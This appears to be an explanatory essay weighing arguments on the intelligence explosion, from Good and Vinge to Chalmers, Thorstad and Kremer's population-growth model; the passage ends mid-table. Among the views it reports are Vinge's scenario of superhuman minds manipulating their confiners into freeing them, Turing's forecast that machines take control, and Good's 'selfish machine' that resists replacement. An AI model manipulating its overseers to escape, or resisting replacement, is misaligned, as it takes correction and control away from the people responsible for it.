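# Would an intelligence explosion make human life unrecognisable?

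## The prediction, and what "unrecognisable" could mean

An intelligence explosion is a predicted period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up the development of better AI systems so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. People who expect an intelligence explosion often also predict that human life will be unrecognisable afterwards, and many writers treat the two predictions as one.

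During 2025, many people doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) was close. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Tim Urban (2015) makes the whole case in *The AI Revolution*, a widely read two-part essay on his blog Wait But Why. Luke Muehlhauser (2015), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe, responded in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. He thought the essay was probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. He agreed with most of it but also corrected a good deal.

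### Urban's argument in four steps

Urban makes the claim in one sentence of the essay's first part, which Gizmodo reprinted in full. If the most advanced species on a planet keeps making larger leaps at an ever faster rate, he reasons, it will at some point make "a leap so great that it completely alters life as they know it" and their idea of what it means to be human. He compares this to evolution, in which successive leaps towards intelligence eventually produced human beings, who changed what it meant for any creature to live on Earth.

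Taken apart, the argument goes like this:

1. Leaps in progress get larger and come faster, because a more advanced society has more knowledge and better tools to advance with.
2. The most advanced species makes these leaps, which on Earth means humans.
3. If the leaps keep growing, one of them eventually changes life entirely.
4. Superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, is that leap.

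Muehlhauser warned readers that the historical claim about growing leaps is "heavily debated". It may hold for information technology but not for energy or transport, and several economists and investors argue that innovation in general has slowed. Muehlhauser added that most of Urban's essay does not depend on who is right, since superintelligence could transform life even if the previous three centuries showed no acceleration. The historical pattern makes the prediction feel natural, but the case for it has to come from what AI systems could do.

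Even if the leaps keep growing, it also doesn't follow that one of them changes everything. Leaps of size 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on grow for ever but never reach 2. Urban himself cites Kurzweil's observation that each wave of technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. So the argument works only if new waves keep arriving, each bigger than the last, with no limit on their size.

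Urban's main sentence describes a species transforming its own life, but in the comparison with evolution, a new species transforms life for all the others, which had no part in it. If superintelligence is the next leap of that kind, humans are in the position of the other animals.

### How the loop is supposed to work

The prediction rests on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one. Urban describes a system that is as intelligent as a dull human and has the goal of making itself smarter. Once it has improved to, say, Einstein's level, it finds the next improvement easier and makes a bigger one, and the cycle continues. In his most dramatic illustration, a system takes decades to reach the understanding of a four-year-old, produces a unified theory of physics within the next hour, and ninety minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent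 than a human.

Muehlhauser accepted the loop for the stretch from AGI to superintelligence, but he expected human engineers to do most of the work up to AGI. He also objected to the ninety minutes, because a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and some of that requires waiting for slow natural processes. Even a one-second experiment is slow for such a system.

Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the take-off, and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes. An older word for this transition is the singularity, which people use to mean different things. In a 2007 essay for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of the singularity into three schools: Accelerating Change, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, links these respectively with Kurzweil, the mathematician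 and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Good. Accelerating Change holds that technological progress speeds up further progress and follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can forecast with some confidence. The Event Horizon school holds that all forecasts fail past a certain point, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth curve that permits forecasts for 2045. Urban noticed the confusion and mostly avoided the word "singularity".

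### Two kinds of runaway growth

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an account of Kurzweil's forecast, explains that a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. It also describes Kurzweil's trend as exponential, but an exponential curve has no such point. A singularity requires a steeper kind of growth, called hyperbolic.

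Suppose some quantity starts at 1 in year 0. It could be economic output, or some measure of technical ability.

| Size reached | Year, if every doubling takes 100 years | Year, if each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate stays constant, and its size is finite in every year. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic. When the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, an unlimited number of doublings fits within 200 years. The formula 200 / (200 − *t*) gives the size in year *t*, starting from 1, and it divides by zero in year 200. The percentage growth rate is proportional to the size, so it doubles each time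 the quantity doubles.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before the date at which its formula reaches infinity. The formula can't be used to predict whether the trend will level off or something new will begin. An exponential trend has no such date, so any date given for the "singularity" is somebody's judgement about when change will seem impossibly quick.

Recursive self-improvement could produce exponential growth, if each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes the same time to build, or hyperbolic growth, if the build time also halves with each generation. Urban has hyperbolic growth in mind. In the second part of his Wait But Why essay (2015), he imagines a machine climbing a staircase of intelligence. It needs years to climb one step near the chimpanzee's level, hours per step once it is two steps above humans, and soon less than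 a second.

Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* cites two thousand years of world economic output and calls the growth "hyper-exponential" because the percentage rate has risen. A reader commented that on a logarithmic scale the same graph looks like a series of separate exponentials, with a straight line since 1950. The reader accepted that output might eventually pass any given bound, but said this is a much weaker claim than that it will do so by 2050.

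### Three questions that come apart

Urban's sentence combines three separate questions: whether an intelligence explosion will happen, whether it would be abrupt, and whether life afterwards would be unrecognisable. Some people answer yes to one and no to another.

The Watershed's *Peri Singular* treats a technological singularity as inevitable but expects it to take time. On this account, change looks sudden only when history is viewed at intervals of centuries, and no physical process runs that fast from day to day. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives a more mechanical reason to separate how fast an explosion would be from whether it will happen. AI could improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so an explosion that needs new factories would move more slowly than one that needs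 only new software.

Experts drew the same distinction in a 2013 survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Wait But Why reports. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow AGI within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. These opinions are old and are poor evidence about the present, but they show that people can be confident that superintelligence will come and still strongly doubt a sudden leap to it.

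Respondents to the same survey also estimated how AGI would turn out for humanity. On average, they put 52% on a good or extremely good outcome, 31% on a bad or extremely bad one, and only 17% on a neutral one. Urban concludes that the experts were pretty sure AGI would be a huge deal. Perhaps they were, but they were rating how good or bad the outcome would be, not how unfamiliar life would become. A world without malaria and with cheap, clean power for everybody would be an extremely good outcome, and a visitor from today would quickly understand it.

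An unrecognisable future could also arrive slowly. Second Thoughts argues that an "Unrecognizable Age" is likely within fifty years but not imminent. In its illustration, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build copies of themselves, doubling every year to reach ten million by 2065. The doubling time then falls to six months, and by 2075 ten trillion robots are working alongside ten trillion digital minds that do research. A reader objected that the robot part requires no human-level AI, only machines that can build machines and correct their own errors. If the reader is right, something very strange could happen in the solar system without an intelligence explosion. Cold Takes, a blog with a long series on why this century may be unusually important, describes another route, in which the ability to copy human minds, rather than design better ones, could set off an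 explosion in productivity.

A sudden change does not require the loop either. Urban mentions that a system might be a single tweak away from becoming 1,000 times more effective. If a human engineer found that tweak, the system would make that jump without recursive self-improvement.

In the remaining combination, an explosion comes quickly but leaves ordinary life much as it was. AI systems might improve enormously inside data centres while hospitals still run three-year drug trials and towns still take ten years to approve a railway. Second Thoughts grants that regulation, worries about jobs and bad political incentives will slow things down "for a while", but expects advanced AI to find ways around them eventually. Someone who believes these obstacles are permanent could accept every technical forecast in the essay and still reject its title.

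### Two senses of "unrecognisable"

A future could be called "unrecognisable" because people living before it could not have predicted it, or because they could not make sense of it if they were placed in it.

Vinge's claim is about prediction. A note on Kurzweil's website to Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, summarises it as the view that no current model of reality is good enough to predict what follows once superhuman AI exists. Urban's best-known image, of a man taken by time machine from 1750 to 2015, is about understanding. The man cannot take in what he sees, and it would make no difference to him if someone in 1750 had forecast it.

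Many events fit only one of the meanings. Hardly anyone in 1985 predicted that the Soviet Union would be gone by 1992, yet a visitor from 1985 could have understood the news from one newspaper. Second Thoughts quotes Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that in 2045 the new machine intelligence will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If he is right, he will have predicted the change forty years ahead, but a person who slept from 2005 to 2045 might still wake up unable to follow anything.

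Failure to understand also comes in degrees. The man from 1750 would be terrified by a telephone but could learn to use one within a week. Urban expects a more permanent failure with superintelligence. He writes that a chimpanzee can get used to seeing a skyscraper but will never realise that anybody built it. He thinks people would be similarly unable to understand a machine only slightly more intelligent than they are, even if it tried to explain itself.

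Urban goes too far when he concludes from this that there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do or what will become of us. We can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the details. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict the result very well. Urban makes a broad prediction himself a few paragraphs later, when he adopts Bostrom's view that the outcomes fall into two groups, one in which humans go extinct and one in which the species never dies out.

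### What exactly would change

"Life as they know it" covers at least four things, and a forecast about one of them may say nothing about the rest.

Daily life is what people do and use each day, such as how they travel to work or pay for bread. The human condition is the set of circumstances that every life has faced so far, including ageing, death, scarcity and the need to work. Human nature means the bodies, minds and motives that people typically have, including a small child's jealousy of a new baby. Human standing is the position of humans as the most capable beings on Earth and the ones who decide what happens there, such as whether a road may go through a wood.

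Human standing is the easiest to overlook, because it has been secure for so long. Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED talks, wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that humans are not the strongest or fastest species and took over the planet because they could think. A machine with much more of that power would be, in his words, "a very big deal". Campanella (2024), in *AI risk management navigating myths and realities*, writes of the need to keep humanity from "being demoted to the status of gorillas". Gorillas have the same bodies and motives as they did before humans existed, and on most days the same routine. They have lost only their say over whether their forest survives. Humans could lose their standing in the same way while little else changed. The reverse is also possible, since a drug that stopped ageing would overturn the human condition but leave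 people entirely in charge.

These four changed by very different amounts between 1750 and 2015. Daily life changed enormously. The human condition changed in part, since far fewer children died and far fewer people went hungry, but everyone still grew old and most adults still had to work. Human nature stayed the same, and children were as jealous as ever. Human standing did too, as humans remained in control of the planet, more firmly than before. Nearly everything that astonishes Urban's traveller, from cars on a motorway to a face-to-face chat with someone on the other side of the country, belongs to daily life. Urban predicts much more than this, including people who may live to 250 or never die and a machine that has every living thing "entirely at its whim". The modern part of his record shows that daily life can change this much in 265 years while human nature and human standing stay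 the same, so the case for a change in those has to rest on what is different about superintelligence.

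## 1951 to 1993: the machine that designs a better machine

Unlike the car and the telephone, superintelligence could do the work of its own inventors. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, discussed where this might lead in about 1951, on a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control.

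In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, Muehlhauser (2012) credits Turing with the idea that machines could take over soon after they became intelligent, because they could learn and improve. He dates the more specific idea of an intelligence explosion to Good in 1959. Turing's forecast is about humans losing their position to machines, which could happen even if machines took a century to surpass them.

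The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled talking with von Neumann, who had worked on the first electronic computers, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

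Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines, a date or a mechanism. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. That would suit a future that nobody can predict, but Ulam doesn't explain whether he and von Neumann meant the term so exactly. Ulam writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of what causes historical events.

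### Good's argument

Good (1962) supplied the mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he pointed out, but only a million of those years to develop the human form. He concluded that a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine but would probably be feasible, and that a small further percentage increase in cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science ever had. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

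Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into the paragraph that almost every later writer quotes. It has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
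4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought someone would probably build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

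The third step is stronger than it looks. If humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, it is the best that human designers can do, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. The argument has a small gap, because Good compares the machine with any one person. Thousands of people working for decades might have built it, and a machine that outdoes each engineer may not outdo all of them working together. Running many copies of the machine would probably close that gap.

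The move from the third step to the fourth is much harder to justify. For one improvement to lead to an explosion, the second machine must be enough of a better designer than the first to make the third machine a comparable advance, and so on. Good needs the premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence, but he never states it.

Good's first three steps are true whether intelligence keeps growing from machine to machine or levels off. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. If every later machine also improves on its designer by 10%, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent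 than the first.

In 1962 Good had considered two ways for the process to stall. A selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, though people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, and the machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for things like finding information and translating. He thought the odds were against a ceiling. An associate editor of the volume suggested in a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

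### Chalmers supplies the missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished AI of human level, AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
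2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The three premises imply that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. If AI+ took thirty years to produce AI++, all three premises could be true without an intelligence explosion (years of progress in months). Prinz (2013), a philosopher responding to Chalmers, read him as predicting that AI++ would probably come, but not in the lifetime of anyone then alive.

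Chalmers qualifies each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to design other intelligent systems. Prinz gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples, and Good's selfish machine would be another. This exception covers only machines that could design a better successor but don't. It doesn't cover a machine that tries as hard as it can and finds the next improvement too difficult, which directly threatens the third premise.

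Chalmers dealt with that problem by stating Good's missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. In support, he compared Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. A 10% increase in capacity might therefore lead to an increase of much more than 10% in the next generation.

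David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this example is too weak to support the thesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he objects first that it comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Returns can be high at the start of a field, but the thesis has to hold through many rounds of improvement. His second objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If we compare design ability alone, there is little reason to call the difference between Turing and an average person small.

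Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers had called the proportionality thesis perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument, and when he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it. Yudkowsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, also recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates, asking how much more thinking ability a system gains when it reinvests the ability it has. He described this subject, which he called "intelligence explosion microeconomics", as an open problem.

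### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. So he doesn't dispute Chalmers's first premise, only the growth that is supposed to follow. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that machine intelligence keeps accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, which is a demanding claim. Even an intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and one that grew 2% a year would need almost 350.

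**The burden of proof.** The claim that growth will be this fast and last this long is extraordinary, by which Thorstad means that it has a low prior probability, so it needs extraordinary evidence. The second and third premises must together meet that standard, and showing that an explosion is physically possible is not enough. An advocate can reply that past growth rates are a poor guide to the prior, because no earlier technology could do its own research. That reply has some force, but it makes an explosion less surprising without showing that one is likely.

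**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at their usual rate only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money. If AI research follows the same pattern, the proportionality thesis fails after some number of rounds, and so does Chalmers's third premise.

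One reply is that research productivity would not decline for artificial researchers as it does for human ones. Thorstad concedes "a sliver of truth" in this, since part of the human difficulty is mastering a growing body of knowledge, which machines do well. But new ideas become harder to find whether humans or machines are looking for them. He also acknowledges that many people who argue for the hypothesis already include declining research productivity in their models.

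In those models, the outcome depends on whether the supply of research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, so declining productivity alone doesn't settle the matter. Chips are an awkward example for Thorstad. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If effort had grown in step with chip capacity, it would have grown far faster than the difficulty. In an intelligence explosion, the product of the research does supply the effort, so much depends on whether better hardware or software yields proportionately more research. Researchers tried to estimate this for AI software in 2025 and 2026.

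Thorstad uses the same history effectively against Bostrom. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the speed of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. He gets runaway growth by assuming that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. To support the assumption, he supposes that capacity used to double every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with the history of chips and software. But the effort was not constant, so the history doesn't support the assumption that improvement gets easier.

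**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** This objection challenges the step from better machines to more intelligent ones, on which both the second and third premises rely. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power use rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad doubts that this means anything useful.

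If these measures track intelligence badly, Thorstad writes, advocates should produce better ones that do show exponential growth. If performance rose slowly because each improvement was harder than the last, he argues, the problem remains in another form. Advocates might also appeal to emergent abilities, which appear suddenly as AI models grow. Thorstad accepts that such leaps happen but wants a reason to expect one that leads to superintelligence.

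The first of these exchanges is less one-sided than he suggests. Strength at chess and Go is usually given as an Elo rating, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, so whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially depends on which we plot. The evidence is a good reason not to infer intelligence directly from transistor counts, but it's much weaker evidence of how design ability grows, because neither Elo nor the odds of winning is a measure of how good a machine would be at designing its successor.

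**Bottlenecks.** An algorithm's slowest part limits its speed. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. His objection is to the word "soon" in the second and third premises.

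His own figure, a tenfold speed-up, would still fit five years of progress into six months, which is already an intelligence explosion. But it wouldn't take machines from human level to as far above humans as humans are above mice within days. A bottleneck also lasts only until somebody finds a way round it, and more intelligent systems might be better at finding one.

Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Packing in more of them means more energy has to pass through a circuit without overheating it, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Any route to better AI will meet limits like these, so machines can't keep designing better machines forever. This counts against the third premise only if the limits come well before AI++.

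There are reasons to think the upper limit on intelligence is far above the human level. Good noted that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, and that nerve cells may be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. The limit on head size doesn't apply to machines. Good also expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as nerve cells. These points don't prove that machines can reach AI++, but together they make it unlikely that physical limits would stop them near the level of a clever human.

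Thorstad makes a strong case against the view that human-level AI would naturally lead to an explosion. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be one, and neither he, Chalmers nor Bostrom defends that certainty well. But Thorstad's objections are stronger against a long run of progress ending in godlike machines than against a few years of very fast progress, and he doesn't measure how much returns decline in AI research itself.

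### Vinge's argument from unpredictability

Vinge (1993) had a separate reason for thinking that the future would be strange. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he accepted Good's account of the runaway but thought that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

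Vinge noted that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each change in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations far faster would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals. Past that point "our models must be discarded", because they describe a world in which humans are the cleverest agents. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had met the problem first. They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, and now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" getting close.

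The argument is that you can predict what a mind will do only if you can think of what it will think of, and you can't if it is much better at thinking than you are. It follows that you can't predict what will happen after the singularity, because such minds will determine it.

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The argument needs only one mind well above the human level, even if that mind could not design a better one. Thorstad's objections to sustained growth therefore do little to weaken it.

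A better objection is that even a beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will win, so unpredictable thoughts can lead to a predictable outcome. But the beginner can predict this only by knowing that the grandmaster wants to win. A grandmaster who wants to lose to a nervous six-year-old will use the same skill to lose, and the moves will be just as hard to predict. If we know that a mind is very capable, we can predict that it will probably get what it wants, but we also need to know what it wants to predict what the world will then look like. Chess also has a fixed object and only two or three possible results, unlike the future of a planet.

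Vinge sometimes reasons about outcomes in this way himself. To show that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine, he asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He can predict the escape without knowing what the advice would be, because he knows that prisoners want to get out. Although he describes the future as hidden behind an opaque wall, he also predicts that superhuman minds will exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that they will copy and merge parts of themselves.

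Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind, which narrows his argument further. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs faster, so we might expect it to reach sooner roughly what humans would have reached eventually. A "strongly superhuman" mind is better in kind, and Vinge doubts that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce one human insight. The claim that we can't foresee its ideas is persuasive for this second kind. His argument therefore makes it likely that strongly superhuman minds would produce things nobody had thought of, and that a detailed forecast of life among them would be worthless. It doesn't show that broad forecasts are impossible, or that a person living through the change couldn't make sense of it.

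Vinge first wrote about the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In 1993, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

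The thirty years passed without a superhuman intelligence in his sense. The wider window has about four years left, and the imminent intelligence explosion that many experts began to predict in early 2026 would fall inside it. Good's predictions did worse, since both 1978 and the end of the twentieth century passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. There would be some very powerful machines, but none that ever "woke up", and people would probably remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. Improvement didn't level off that early, as the 114 billion transistors of 2022 show, although many forecasters expect it to this decade and most of the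 rest think it already has. The absence, or at least lateness, of this sign of failure is little evidence that the rest of the forecast was right, because Vinge expected the software to be the tricky part, with "lots of false starts", and thought that self-aware machines would come only after the hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

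## 1960 to 2005: does history move in ever larger leaps?

Vinge relied on a few decades of improvement in computer hardware. Urban's argument depends on a much longer trend, because its first step is that leaps in progress get larger and come faster throughout history. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation for world population in *Science* that seemed to capture such a trend. According to the equation, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

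### The doomsday equation

Population is a reasonable measure of progress over thousands of years, because for most of that time better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the curve that fitted them best. If *t* is the year, then:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

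The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Population therefore doubles whenever the time left halves, which makes the growth hyperbolic. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The three also had a reason to expect this shape. Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their population growth, but people can communicate and work together, so extra people may make life safer for everyone. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the population follows a hyperbola.

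Von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960). The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The serious proposal was to halve the birth rate, so that the average family had slightly more than two children.

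About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came, going by the United Nations estimate for July 2026 reported in El Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026). The US Census Bureau's figure, reported in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026), is 8.2 billion. The table takes its actual populations up to 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and its 2023 figure from the World Bank data that Yakovenko used.

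| Middle of the year | Population by the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

Writers disagree about when the population departed from the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says that population fell behind from about 1993. Both can be right, because the growth rate fell behind long before the population did. In the 1960s the population grew by about 2% a year, when the equation required only about 1.6%. Growth then slowed while the required rate kept rising, and the two rates crossed in about 1974. By then the population was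 so far ahead of the curve that it took another twenty years to fall behind. As late as 1987, an article in Umpleby's list of checks on the equation was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and women have 2.23 children on average. This is almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues asked for, though they thought it would take some deliberate control mechanism.

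Yakovenko fitted a new curve to world population that follows a hyperbola from 1700 to 2000, then slows to a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The curve fits those three centuries well but is a poor guide to the next few years. It implies growth of less than 0.4% in 2026, when the UN estimate is 0.83%. The Census Bureau expects the population to peak in 2092, at 10.6 billion.

### More people, more ideas, more people

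Kremer, an economist, proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer therefore assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that technology limits population. When somebody invents a better plough, incomes rise above subsistence and more children survive. The population grows until there is so little land per person that incomes are back where they started. Population then grows in step with technology. In symbols, if *p* is population, *g* is research productivity per person and 1 − *α* is the share of output that goes to land:

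growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* ÷ (1 − *α*)

So the growth rate of population is proportional to population, as in von Foerster's equation.

As a check, Kremer's own table shows a world population of 425 million in 1500 and growth of 0.25% a year over the next century, or about 0.6 percentage points per billion people. The ratio was about 0.5 in 1900 and 0.7 in 1960. It varied far more in the distant past, and around 5000 BC it was more than ten times its 1500 level. In 2026 it is 0.1. If it had stayed at 0.6, the world's population would now be growing by about 5% a year.

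Kremer's most interesting evidence comes from comparing regions that were isolated from one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas almost completely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The larger regions had more people and so, by Kremer's theory, should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had better land than Australia but roughly the same population density, and its people lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and polished stone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that the four regions still inhabited had only a one in 24 chance of ranking in the same order by technology as by land area if the order were random.

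The comparison is good evidence that large connected populations advance faster, but even ruling out chance wouldn't show that the number of inventors is the reason. A larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, for example.

Kremer could also explain why the acceleration stopped. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so once technology improves quickly enough, incomes rise, and people with high incomes have fewer children. New ideas then stop increasing the population, although a larger population would still produce more ideas. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of the singularity, and suggests that AI could restart the acceleration by turning money into researchers. Economists have since based forecasts of explosive growth on this possibility.

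Kremer's model also bears on Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find. In one version, every invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so each percentage gain takes more inventions than the last. Population growth still accelerates, but doubling the population raises its growth rate by about 60% instead of 100%. Growth can therefore accelerate even as problems get harder if each advance adds enough researchers, as apparently happened for most of history.

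### A curve or a staircase

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history differently. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, treats it as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He used estimates of total world output going back two million years, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison. His preferred model gives these figures:

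| What grew | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains of the largest-brained animals | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
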